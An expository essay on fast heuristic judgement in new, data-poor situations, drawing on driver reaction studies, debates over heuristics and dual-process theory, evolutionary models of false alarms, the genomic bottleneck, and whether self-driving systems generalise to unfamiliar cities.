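# Fast heuristic thinking in new, data-poor situations, and whether AI systems can match it

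## What fast heuristic thinking is and what makes a situation new

Fast heuristic thinking means making judgements and decisions within seconds, using simple rules that draw on only part of the available information. Psychologists call these rules heuristics. For example, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger might pick the one with a university. The university is a cue, a piece of information that helps to predict what one wants to know. Economists and psychologists have studied heuristics since the 1950s, mostly in people. Biologists have since taken up the subject to ask why natural selection would favour quick, error-prone responses, as have engineers who want machines to act as sensibly as people often do when data are scarce.

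In *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, Coley, Wesley and colleagues (2008) put 24 drivers in a situation of this kind, using a simulator at TRL, a British transport research company. On a simulated motorway, a car ahead left the road and hit the support of an overhead gantry, and one end of the gantry's crossbeam fell to the ground 150 or 200 metres in front of the driver. Each driver made a single run and was free to brake, steer or carry on. Timed from the moment of impact, 21 of the 24 released the accelerator after 0.63 seconds on average, the only response that came in well under a second. Drivers braked after 1.53 seconds on average, with the quickest at 1.15, and steered after 1.54 seconds on average. Nine drivers stopped short of the gantry and four never braked. Either course was safe, because the fallen beam left room to pass underneath.

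Drivers braked more slowly for the collapsing gantry, but the trial cannot separate the effect of its strangeness from the effect of its distance. Coley and colleagues suggest that an experienced driver has no "pre-programmed" response to a collapsing gantry. In the same simulator, drivers who were not yet expecting cars and pedestrians to enter the road braked for them after 0.85 seconds. But they took 3.52 seconds to brake for a stationary car, a familiar object, when it came into view some 200 metres ahead. Response times also depend heavily on urgency. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, report that average response times to a braking car ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds across published experiments, and that the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the variance. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping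 Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object in the road. None of these figures is a constant of the human brain.

Engström and colleagues, who work at the self-driving car company Waymo, describe that second or so as a change of belief. The driver starts with a prior, an assumption held before any evidence from the present situation arrives, that the car ahead will keep going. The driver therefore predicts that the image of that car will hardly grow. If the image expands quickly, which researchers call looming, the evidence is surprising. The surprise can be measured as −log P(E), the negative logarithm of the probability of the evidence E under the driver's prediction. As surprising evidence accumulates, the driver's belief shifts, not necessarily consciously, and when the new belief crosses a threshold the driver brakes or swerves. A driver with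 a low threshold responds early and sometimes overreacts, while one with a high threshold may respond too late. The researchers fitted a simple version of this model to real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, so applying it to falling gantries is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

### Two meanings of "fast" and two of "new"

"Fast" can mean answering soon after the first sign of trouble, or needing only a few examples to learn to answer well. The gantry drivers did both, since they acted within a couple of seconds and had presumably never seen a gantry fall.

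Quick responses very often depend on long experience. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and longtime defender of intuition, defines it in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* as a feeling that comes from long experience, appears quickly, and has reasons the person is unaware of. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, likewise supposes that most quick responses were laborious at first and became automatic through repetition. Similarly, an image classifier can label a photograph in milliseconds after training on a million others, but its speed doesn't show how well it would learn to recognize something new from five photographs.

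A situation can be new to an individual but not to its lineage. An animal meeting its first predator, for example, may respond in a way that selection shaped over thousands of generations of such encounters. Other situations are new to both, so neither inheritance nor experience provides a ready response.

For a learned model, training plays roughly the role of the lineage. The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training examples came, along with their frequencies. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that this distribution does not cover. A question that a language model receives for the first time in a session may closely resemble thousands of examples in its training text. The parallel with lineage is loose, because training also has something in common with a person's upbringing and education. An impressive first response is hard to interpret without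 knowing what the training data contained, because it may reflect similar training examples rather than an ability to handle novelty.

The gantry collapse is hard to classify as new or familiar. Our ancestors never drove at motorway speed, but they did meet solid objects that suddenly blocked their way, and drivers practise braking every day. The event was new if described as a collapsing gantry, but familiar if described as a large object in the driver's lane. Much of the ability to respond well quickly probably consists in describing a strange case broadly enough that it matches a familiar one. This will fail when the broad description leaves out something that matters.

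### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, which economists now often call Knightian uncertainty, nobody can state the odds. For example, a driver has no data on how often gantries fall.

The distinction matters because the standard theory of rational choice requires known probabilities. Herbert Simon described the theory's requirements in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Let V(s) be the value of an outcome s, and Pₐ(s) the probability that s follows if one does a. The rational act is the one with the largest sum Σ Pₐ(s)V(s) over all outcomes. The chooser must therefore be able to list the outcomes, rank all of them consistently and attach a definite probability to each. A more cautious rule, max-min, picks the act whose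 worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. But it still requires the full list of outcomes, and Simon observed that such schemes leave no room for "unanticipated consequences".

Many statisticians would answer that a person can always assign subjective odds. Engström and colleagues in effect do this for the driver, with a probability distribution over what the car ahead will do. But such a distribution covers only the possibilities that somebody has thought to include. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens next. Situations new to both the individual and the lineage often involve possibilities that nobody has included, and calculating with odds is least useful there.

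### Three views of heuristics

Simon gave up the search for the best act and asked what rational behaviour could be for organisms with the information and computing capacity they actually have, an approach economists call bounded rationality. His house seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, since offers may come one at a time and a refused buyer may not return. In chess, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ sequences. Simon found that by looking only for a move that leads to some clearly won position, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in each of two middle-game positions. The method does not guarantee that a satisfactory act exists, or that there is only one. The gantry drivers had at least two, stopping short and driving under the beam, and no reason to spend time comparing them.

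In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics that people use to judge probabilities and quantities. People judge how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how typical of the class it looks (representativeness), judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimate a number by adjusting from whatever figure is at hand (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman called these rules "highly economical and usually effective", but added that they lead to systematic and predictable errors. They compared them to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, because distant things usually look blurred. In poor visibility everything is blurred, so people often overestimate distances. They use the same cue as always and notice nothing wrong, but the relation between sharpness and distance has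 changed.

Gigerenzer objects to judging people's answers against the rules of logic and probability, as Tversky and Kahneman did. He asks instead how well a rule performs in the environment where people use it. On this view, whether a heuristic is rational depends on the environment, and in a suitable one, a heuristic that ignores information can beat a method that uses all of it. The usual examples are take-the-best, which decides using only the most reliable cue that separates the options, and tallying, which counts cues and weights them equally. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell* he also argues that speed need not reduce accuracy. Experienced handball players who watched a frozen game scene usually made better choices immediately than after time to reflect.

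These positions are closer than their supporters' quarrels suggest, since all three allow that simple rules often work and sometimes fail. Gigerenzer also limits his defence. He says that novices do better with more time, and so do people facing artificial tasks they have never seen. If he is right, an expert's quick judgement in a familiar field is poor evidence about anyone's quick judgement in an unfamiliar one.

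### Two systems, and the trouble with them

Kahneman later popularized the division of the mind into System 1, which is fast, effortless and largely unconscious, and System 2, which is slow, effortful and deliberate. Demonstrations usually use problems where the two systems favor different answers. In one, people choose a tray to draw a marble from and win a prize if the marble is red. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. Many people prefer the large tray because it holds more red marbles, even though it offers a 9% chance of winning and the small tray offers 10%. On the traditional account, System 1 responds to the number of red marbles, and only System 2 can work out the ratio.

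De Neys finds little support for such a strict division of labour. He describes experiments in which people answer immediately, under time pressure or while memorising something, and then answer again with as much time as they want. People whose second answer is right often gave the same answer the first time. In one large study, such constraints lowered accuracy on classic problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys admits that the experiments cannot rule out some brief deliberation before the first answer, but they make it hard to treat the quick answer as the biased one.

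Keren and Schul made a more basic objection in 2009. The two-system picture requires certain properties to occur together, so that fast processes are also effortless and unconscious. Gigerenzer, citing them among others, sees little evidence that mental processes fall into two such groups and substantial evidence that they do not. Melnikoff and Bargh make the same argument in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). Their best-known example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind is "ten cents", which is wrong. According to the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, they argue that this answer is uncontrollable but also intentional, since it comes only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle. "Uncontrollable" is somewhat too strong,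 because some people in De Neys's experiments get such problems right at the first attempt, but the answer still combines properties that the two-system picture assigns to different systems.

Defenders of the distinction have conceded some points to their critics. Evans and Stanovich (2013) begin their reply by quoting critics, including Keren and Schul's charge that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity". *The dual-process turn* (2016), which argues that the newer defences also fail, reports that both men now distinguish two types of process. Type 1 processes run autonomously, while Type 2 processes use working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is thinking about. Speed is no longer part of the definition. According to the slides *Dual Process Theories of Higher Cognition Advancing the Debate*, Evans considers it a fallacy to infer a Type 1 process from a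 fast response.

Simpler definitions of "fast" and "slow" are enough for comparing people with machines. A fast process responds in one quick step, while a slow process gathers evidence or reasons over several steps. Whether either process involves effort or awareness is a separate question, which may have no clear meaning for a machine.

### What a machine would have to match

Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, proposed Kahneman's theory as a guide for building machines. They linked the successes of machine learning at the time to huge datasets, and said machines still lacked several human abilities, including the ability to adapt quickly to new scenarios. The paper poses research questions and presents no system to test, but it helps identify what a machine would need in order to do what the gantry drivers did.

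It would need to be fast relative to the time the situation allows. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 150 metres in just under five seconds, so an answer that takes ten seconds would come too late there, though it would be fast enough for a chess game by post.

To match this kind of thinking, an AI system would have to manage with little or no data from the situation at hand. It may use what it inherits from its designers or from training, just as the driver may use what evolution and experience provide, but a fair comparison has to count that inheritance.

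The third need is competence on new cases, and the two senses of "new" require separate tests. Good responses to inputs that are new in the session but well covered in training show that the machine has a useful prior, but not how it would respond to inputs outside the training distribution.

Last, the machine would need some way to tell when its quick answer is unreliable, so that it can hand the decision to a slower process or a person, or take a simple action known in advance to be safe, such as slowing down. De Neys offers a possible mechanism for this in people. If two intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1, uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|, and deliberation begins when U passes a threshold. An entirely new problem that prompts no intuition has U = 1, the maximum, so it triggers deliberation. But the formula can miss a new problem that resembles an old one. Such a problem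 may prompt a single strong intuition, of strength 0.8 for instance. U is then only 0.2, and the person accepts the quick answer without deliberating, as does the driver who misjudges a distance in fog.

Surprise is another sign that a situation is new. Evidence can be improbable under every expectation the driver holds, even when the driver has no name for what is happening. The models in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) express surprise as a quantity that an automated car could compute while driving. They depend on the expectations being good and on something observable violating them in time. Too much distrust can also be dangerous, because a car that stopped for every unfamiliar shadow would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

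## Evolutionary models of fast, error-prone responses

A grazing animal that hears a twig snap has to trade speed against accuracy. If it runs from every noise, it loses feeding time, but if it waits to be sure, a predator may catch it. Evolutionary biologists ask what threshold for running would let the animal leave the most offspring over many such encounters. Because being caught is much worse than losing some feeding time, selection could favour an animal that often runs when there is no predator.

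### One look or many

Trimmer, Houston and colleagues (2008), in *Mammalian choices*, modelled an animal that forages until it judges a predator likely enough to make leaving worthwhile. Each episode begins with a single stimulus, such as a movement at the edge of its vision. Let v be the value of continued foraging, c the cost of leaving for a safe place, and p the probability, before the stimulus, that a predator is there. S(T) is the animal's chance of surviving a predator if it flees after taking time T to decide. The payoffs, in units of reproductive success, are:

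| | Keep foraging | Flee |
|---|---|---|
| No predator | v | v − c |
| Predator | 0 | S(T) · (v − c) |

The fast detector takes one reading, x, and decides at once, so the animal survives a real predator with probability s = S(0) if it flees. Readings vary at random around an average that is higher when a predator is present. Let f₁(x) be the probability density of a reading with a predator there, and f₀(x) its density without one. Fleeing gains s(v − c) if there is a predator and wastes c if there is none, so it pays when p · f₁(x) · s(v − c) exceeds (1 − p) · f₀(x) · c. Rearranged, the rule is to flee when

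f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − p)c / (p · s · (v − c)).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the reading points to a predator. Take v = 10, c = 1 and s = 1, with the two average readings 3 standard deviations apart, a difference that a person would find fairly easy to detect. At p = 0.1 the required ratio is 0.9 / (0.1 × 9) = 1. The cut-off then lies midway between the two averages, and the animal misses about 7% of predators and flees from about 7% of harmless stimuli. At p = 0.5 the required ratio drops to 0.11, so the animal runs even when the reading is several times more probable without a predator. It misses about 1% of predators but flees from 22% of harmless stimuli. Its senses are equally accurate in both cases, and in both it runs once the probability of a predator, given the reading, passes 10%.

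The slow detector keeps taking readings, adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, and triggers flight when the total reaches a threshold. Until then, the animal keeps feeding and watching, without ever concluding that it is safe for good. This procedure is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945 and which needs the fewest readings for a given error rate.

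A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait, T, and survival falls with the wait as s · e^(−qT), where q measures how quickly the danger grows. If a is the share of harmless episodes that end in flight, the chance of surviving a predator is s · aᵏ. The exponent is k = (−μ + √(μ² + 2qσ²)) / σ², where μ and σ² are the drift and variance of the running total per unit of time when a predator is there. When evidence comes in quickly, k is small and a higher threshold reduces survival only slightly. The best false-alarm rate satisfies aᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − p)c / (p · s · k · (v − c)), where the right-hand side is the fast detector's ratio divided by k.

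Working these formulas through with q = 1, and with evidence arriving at the rate that Trimmer and colleagues used for their graphs, gives the following:

| Chance of a predator | Fast: false alarms / deaths | Slow: false alarms / deaths | Payoff: fast | Payoff: slow | Payoff: linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% / 11% | 1% / 12% | 9.86 | 9.88 | 9.90 |
| 10% | 7% / 7% | 3% / 10% | 9.78 | 9.78 | 9.83 |
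| 50% | 22% / 1% | 26% / 4% | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.38 |

(False alarms are a share of harmless episodes, and deaths a share of episodes with a predator.)

The slow detector does slightly better when predators are rare, because it avoids needless flights. When predator prevalence is 50%, the fast detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, because every moment of looking is dangerous and the slow detector must decide on weak evidence. The fast detector's advantage depends partly on the assumption that its decision takes no time.

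Linking the two detectors helps if the slow one's settings take the fast one's result into account. In the simplest arrangement, the slow detector takes over whenever the fast one has not triggered flight. But if the slow detector keeps the settings that suit it when working alone, then above p ≈ 0.79 it triggers flight immediately and the fast detector's reading makes no difference. The last column of the table assumes that the slow detector's settings are adjusted for the fast one not having triggered flight. At p = 0.5, that result cuts the chance of a predator from 50% to about 1.6%, so the animal can wait for much stronger evidence before fleeing.

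A poor fast detector can still make this pair worse than the slow detector alone. The best design adjusts both thresholds and leaves some ambiguous readings to the slow detector. Passing the raw reading to the slow detector as well adds almost nothing. The gains are small compared with the effect of p, but an animal meets many possible threats, and Trimmer and colleagues argue that small gains repeated so often could keep a fast system in the brain long after a more accurate one had evolved.

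Trimmer and colleagues assume that evolution and learning have given the animal the correct value of p, which limits how well their model applies to unfamiliar situations. The model explains quick, error-prone responses to dangers that the lineage has met many times, but it doesn't cover dangers that are new to the lineage. It also predicts that animals will rely mostly on the slow detector for familiar dangers that are rare.

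### The disputed short cut in the brain

Trimmer and colleagues call their fast detector "thalamic" and their slow one "cortical", following the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who studied how rats learn to fear a sound. His "low road" carries crude signals from the thalamus, the brain's relay for the senses, straight to the amygdala, which sets off defensive reactions. A slower "high road" passes through the cortex. For vision, Trimmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people react to a picture of a snake or spider shown too briefly for them to report seeing it.

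In 2010 Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs disputed the claim that primates have this visual short cut. They argued that nobody had shown a working route, that the part of the thalamus involved is closely linked to the cortex, and that the cortex processes images quickly. They also pointed to a patient with no functioning amygdala who still detected fearful faces rapidly. In their view, visual signals reach the amygdala by many routes, most of which involve the cortex.

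Defenders of the short cut, such as Beatrice de Gelder and Marco Tamietto, reply that some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to emotional faces that they say they cannot see. In 2016 Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes in the amygdalas of epilepsy patients. The amygdala began responding to fearful faces after 74 milliseconds, well before the visual cortex responded to the fear in them, and only the coarse, blurry content of the faces triggered this early response. Threatening scenes did not trigger it. The recordings are good evidence for some fast route for faces, but much weaker evidence for a general predator alarm.

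The model can hold whichever way the dispute is settled, because it needs only a quick process and a slower one, wherever they are in the brain. Trimmer and colleagues mention that bees, whose brains are built quite differently from ours, also trade speed against accuracy. The dispute is a bigger problem for the historical claim that mammals kept an ancient short cut because it saved lives, since that claim requires the short cut to exist.

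### False alarms as the cheaper mistake

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to medicine. Pain, cough, vomiting and panic usually do the body little harm, while failing to respond to a real threat can be fatal. If a response protects completely, the best rule is to respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds the harm from responding divided by the harm from the danger. Suppose running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should then run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, but 99% is the upper limit, because the animal also runs from noises that are much more likely to be a lion.

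Nesse's rule is the fast detector's rule with s = 1. The animal loses c by responding and v by missing a predator, so the threshold is c/v, which is 10% in the worked example. About 39% of the animal's flights are false alarms at p = 0.1, and about 18% at p = 0.5.

Error management theory extends the argument to beliefs. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed it in 2000, and Haselton later developed it with Daniel Nettle. They argue that if one kind of mistake regularly harmed our ancestors more than its opposite, selection should have biased human judgement towards the less harmful mistake. For example, people tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, which leaves them time to spare.

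But frequent false alarms don't require a biased belief. The animal in the worked example may correctly estimate the chance of a predator at 11% and run anyway. Someone who checks the stove three times before a holiday may know that it is off. To support error management theory over the simpler account, researchers have to measure what people believe separately from what they do.

All these accounts are hard to test, because nobody can observe which predators an ancestor faced or what it lost by fleeing or staying. If an animal misses 1% of predators and flees from 22% of harmless stimuli, its behavior fits the model equally well with p = 0.5 and a life worth ten flights, or with p = 0.1 and a life worth 82 flights. More realistic models tend to make the problem worse. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, for instance, also considers how dwindling energy reserves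 affect the decision to flee, which adds another quantity that is hard to measure in the wild. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* points out that evolved traits are never optimal by design and only have to work reliably enough, so a researcher can always blame a poor fit on imperfect evolution.

Trimmer and colleagues suggest two ways to test their own model. The different ways of linking the detectors produce similar payoffs but different response times, so an experimenter could vary the chance of a threat and time the animal's escapes. An experimenter could also give the cortex extra work and check whether the fast system then makes more of the decisions.

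Inherited alarms may also be poorly suited to modern life. *Evolutionary psychiatry* argues that people now live with much less danger than their ancestors did, so oversensitive defences produce many false alarms and much needless suffering. In the model, an animal whose fast detector is set for p = 0.5 but which lives where p is 0.001 loses about 0.2 units of reproduction per episode compared with a well-adjusted neighbour, while one set for 0.001 that lives where p is 0.5 loses about 2.2. Too much alarm therefore reduces reproduction far less than too little, though the model does not account for what a panic attack feels like. Nesse concludes that doctors can usually block such responses safely but must watch for exceptions, such as a patient who develops pneumonia after surgery because a drug has suppressed coughing too much.

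A false alarm is poor evidence of such a mismatch, however, because even a perfectly adjusted detector would produce many false alarms in its original environment. To show a mismatch, researchers need evidence that the detector's threshold has not adjusted to a safer world.

### What fits into a genome

An inherited response also has to be encoded in the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the size of the human genome with the information needed to specify the brain's full wiring. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has 3 × 10⁹ letters worth two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is roughly 600,000 times too small. A roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections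 could inherit a complete plan, but a mammal can inherit only rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

Even so, many animals behave competently almost from birth. Mice respond defensively to looming shapes, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species dig the burrows typical of their biological parents. Zador's explanation is that early competence helps animals survive. If two species reach the same adult ability, but one starts at 98% of it and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second. Learning is useful when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

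Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful, because rules compact enough to pass through it are more likely to be general. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger than ours, but even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to hold a wiring plan for the human brain.

Inherited responses need not be simple heuristics, because a short instruction can specify a very complicated network. Zador's example is the instruction to find, given the rules of Go, the network that plays the game as well as possible. The bottleneck limits the length of the instructions, but a brain grown from short instructions could still weigh many cues.

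Zador and colleagues later tried the idea in artificial neural networks, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

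Their large network for reading handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. When rebuilt from a "genome" of 1,973 parameters, the network read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. With a genome of 613 parameters, it read 79% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt connections, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the genome had captured more than the overall distribution of connection strengths.

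To show why selection would reward such a start, Shuvaev and colleagues multiplied an individual's chance of being alive at each step by 1 − α(1 − c), where c is here the share of correct responses and α is the importance of the task for survival. With α = 0.1, an individual that starts with 94% correct responses has a 99.4% chance of surviving the first step, while one that starts by guessing has a 91% chance. After several dozen generations, the well-prepared individuals had replaced the rest.

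These test digits were new to the individual network, but they came from the same collection as the digits that had shaped its genome. Results were mixed when the images were new to both the network and the genome. A network with a genome formed on digits learned pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one with random connections. A genome formed on colour photographs of animals and vehicles did help with house numbers. The benefit came from the early layers, which pick up general features of images, and passing on only the last two layers slowed learning.

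The experiment closest to a sudden change of circumstances used a simulated cheetah. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to move by tumbling or by sliding along on its back. With a compressed genome, it ran normally from its first attempt. When the researchers then increased gravity by half, the cheetah with the compressed genome also did badly at first, but it recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than one that had inherited its connections uncompressed. The compressed genome therefore helped the cheetah adapt but did not give it a good first response. Real inheritance may also work differently, because in this experiment each generation's learning feeds directly back into the genome, which the researchers acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

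### Placing many bets, or training for what one expects

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that evolution has a way of coping with new situations that machine learning mostly lacks. Evolution, in their phrase, diversifies and filters. Lineages try many ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future, and unforeseen events eliminate the bad bets. Because species are part of each other's surroundings, evolution also keeps producing new surprises. Machine learning developers usually anticipate and train instead. They collect the problems they expect, add some variations, train a single system on them and release it into a world that keeps changing.

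They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its standard goal is to maximize G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where each R is a reward and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a disaster a thousand steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full weight. Evolution does not discount later events in this way. Trilobites did well for over 200 million years and still died out when better-equipped competitors and predators appeared.

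Lehman and colleagues also doubt that a network's ability to generalize will fill the gap. A network that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap will probably classify an unknown species as food if its measurements fall among the edible ones. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone, for much the same reason that Nesse's animal runs from a noise. Many inherited rules are cautious in this way. A toad, for example, tries to eat small moving things and avoids large ones, a rule crude enough to work on animals no toad has met.

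Lehman and colleagues' favourite success story is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly. The example is weaker than it looks, because people notice the species that take over a lake and rarely hear of the ones that died in the tank or soon after leaving it. The filter also works by killing, so the robustness belongs mainly to the surviving lineages and gives little assurance about how any one animal will respond to something new. A company that releases a single car model wants that assurance before the first accident. The contrast with machine learning is also less sharp across the industry as a whole, since competing developers release many different systems and drop those that fail. Lehman and colleagues themselves count market competition as diversifying and filtering.

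They give one example that can be checked. They wrote that it "currently seems exceedingly ambitious" to train a driving system only in the United States and then use it in the United Kingdom without further training, whereas people regularly manage the switch, if uncomfortably.

Despite more than 170 million driverless miles in the United States, Waymo did not attempt this when it came to London. Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* reports that people drove the cars manually from December 2025. They covered tens of thousands of miles, and Waymo used this experience to train its software in a simulated London, according to its *Autonomous driving in London* (2026). The software began driving on London's streets only after that, in the spring of 2026, with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo's chief product officer told Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*,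 that sirens and the meaning of flashing lights differ from city to city.

The British company Wayve has come closer, in the opposite direction. It first tried its UK system in the United States with no American training. Performance initially lagged, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American driving data, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. The magazine says the system reached British levels after 500 hours of data, collected over eight weeks, while Autonomous Vehicle International says only that it was "approaching" them. The figures are Wayve's own. They support Lehman and colleagues on the system's first encounter with American roads, but they also suggest that the gap closes with much less data than "exceedingly ambitious" might imply.

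Wayve has since made larger claims. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model through 90 cities in 90 days without retraining, under human supervision. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of them, or about 13 cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, now puts the total at more than 500 cities "zero-shot", which it defines as having no fine-tuning for the particular city. But the training data for the 90-city tour came from partners and from fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. It included both left-hand and right-hand traffic, so the kinds of traffic were largely familiar to the system even where the streets were new.

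London's first robotaxis don't settle the matter either. Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers there in September 2026, and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) emphasized that drivers were still on board. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars run under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The drivers' presence is therefore not evidence that the software needs them. The service also doesn't test how the software handles unfamiliar roads, because Wayve had trained on London's streets for years.

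None of these companies has reported the exact experiment that Lehman and colleagues had in mind. The human side of their comparison is also not quite fair, because tourists who hire a car at Heathrow have usually heard that the British drive on the left, even though they don't have a hundred hours to practise.

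## Why ignoring information can help when data are scarce

A tourist who has driven in Britain for an hour has learned something about British roads, but some of that will reflect chance events, such as meeting two unusually polite lorry drivers or a junction with odd markings. Anyone with few observations has to decide how much weight to give them. Statisticians can work out when it helps to ignore part of what one has seen. The heuristics they have analysed most closely are take-the-best and tallying.

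### Take-the-best and tallying

Both rules compare two options, for example to decide which of two cities has more people. In the standard version each cue is a yes or a no, and "yes" usually points to the larger city. A cue's validity, v, is the share of correct answers it gives when it separates the options:

v = R / (R + W)

R is the number of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right city, and W is the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. Suppose that in ten past comparisons only one of the two cities had an airport, and that this city was the larger one nine times. The airport cue then has a validity of 0.9. Comparisons in which both cities or neither had an airport don't count.

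In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe take-the-best as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. The decision-maker goes through the cues from highest to lowest validity, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses the option that cue favours, or guesses if no cue separates them. In tallying, the decision-maker counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more, or guesses if there is a tie.

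Here are two imaginary cities:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Top-division football team | 0.8 | yes | no |
| University | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Trade fair | 0.6 | no | yes |

Take-the-best checks the airport first, which doesn't distinguish A from B, and then the football team, which favors A. It picks A without using the university or the trade fair. Tallying picks B, which has three cues to A's two.

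A more thorough method weighs every cue. If the cues are independent given which city is larger, the best weight for each is ln(v / (1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity. The football team then gives A 1.39 points, while the university and the trade fair together give B 1.25. A is the better answer, but with a probability of only 53%. If the trade fair's validity were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the answer would be B. In a sample of twenty comparisons, that would mean the trade fair was right thirteen times instead of twelve. With so few comparisons, one chance result can therefore decide the answer even if the calculation is correct.

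### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many travellers each use a separate sample of past journeys to predict how long the next bus journey from the airport will take. Bias is the gap between their average prediction and the true average journey time. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the variation from one journey to the next, which nobody can predict.

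Let the true average be 33 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. One traveller ignores all observations and says "half an hour". Another takes the average of the journeys seen so far. A third blends the two numbers, giving the observed average a weight of b² / (b² + σ²/n), where b is the error of the half-hour rule (3 minutes), σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of journeys. The expected squared errors are:

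| Method | After 5 journeys | After 50 journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour rule | 9 + 0 + 100 = 109 | 9 + 0 + 100 = 109 |
| Observed average | 0 + 20 + 100 = 120 | 0 + 2 + 100 = 102 |
| Blend | 4.3 + 1.9 + 100 = 106.2 | 0.3 + 1.3 + 100 = 101.6 |

(Each sum gives bias², variance and noise, in that order.)

The rigid half-hour rule beats the observed average for the first eleven journeys and does worse after that. The blend beats both throughout, but to choose its weight the traveller needs some idea of how wrong the half-hour rule is likely to be.

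The same thing happens when people fit curves to data. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer fitted polynomials to London's temperature on 50 random days of 2000 and used them to predict the other days. A polynomial of degree 4 gave the best predictions, although one of degree 12 fit the sampled days more closely. They also invented a city whose true temperature curve was a cubic. With 30 noisy readings, a quadratic predicted that city's temperature better than a polynomial of degree 10, even though only the latter can match a cubic.

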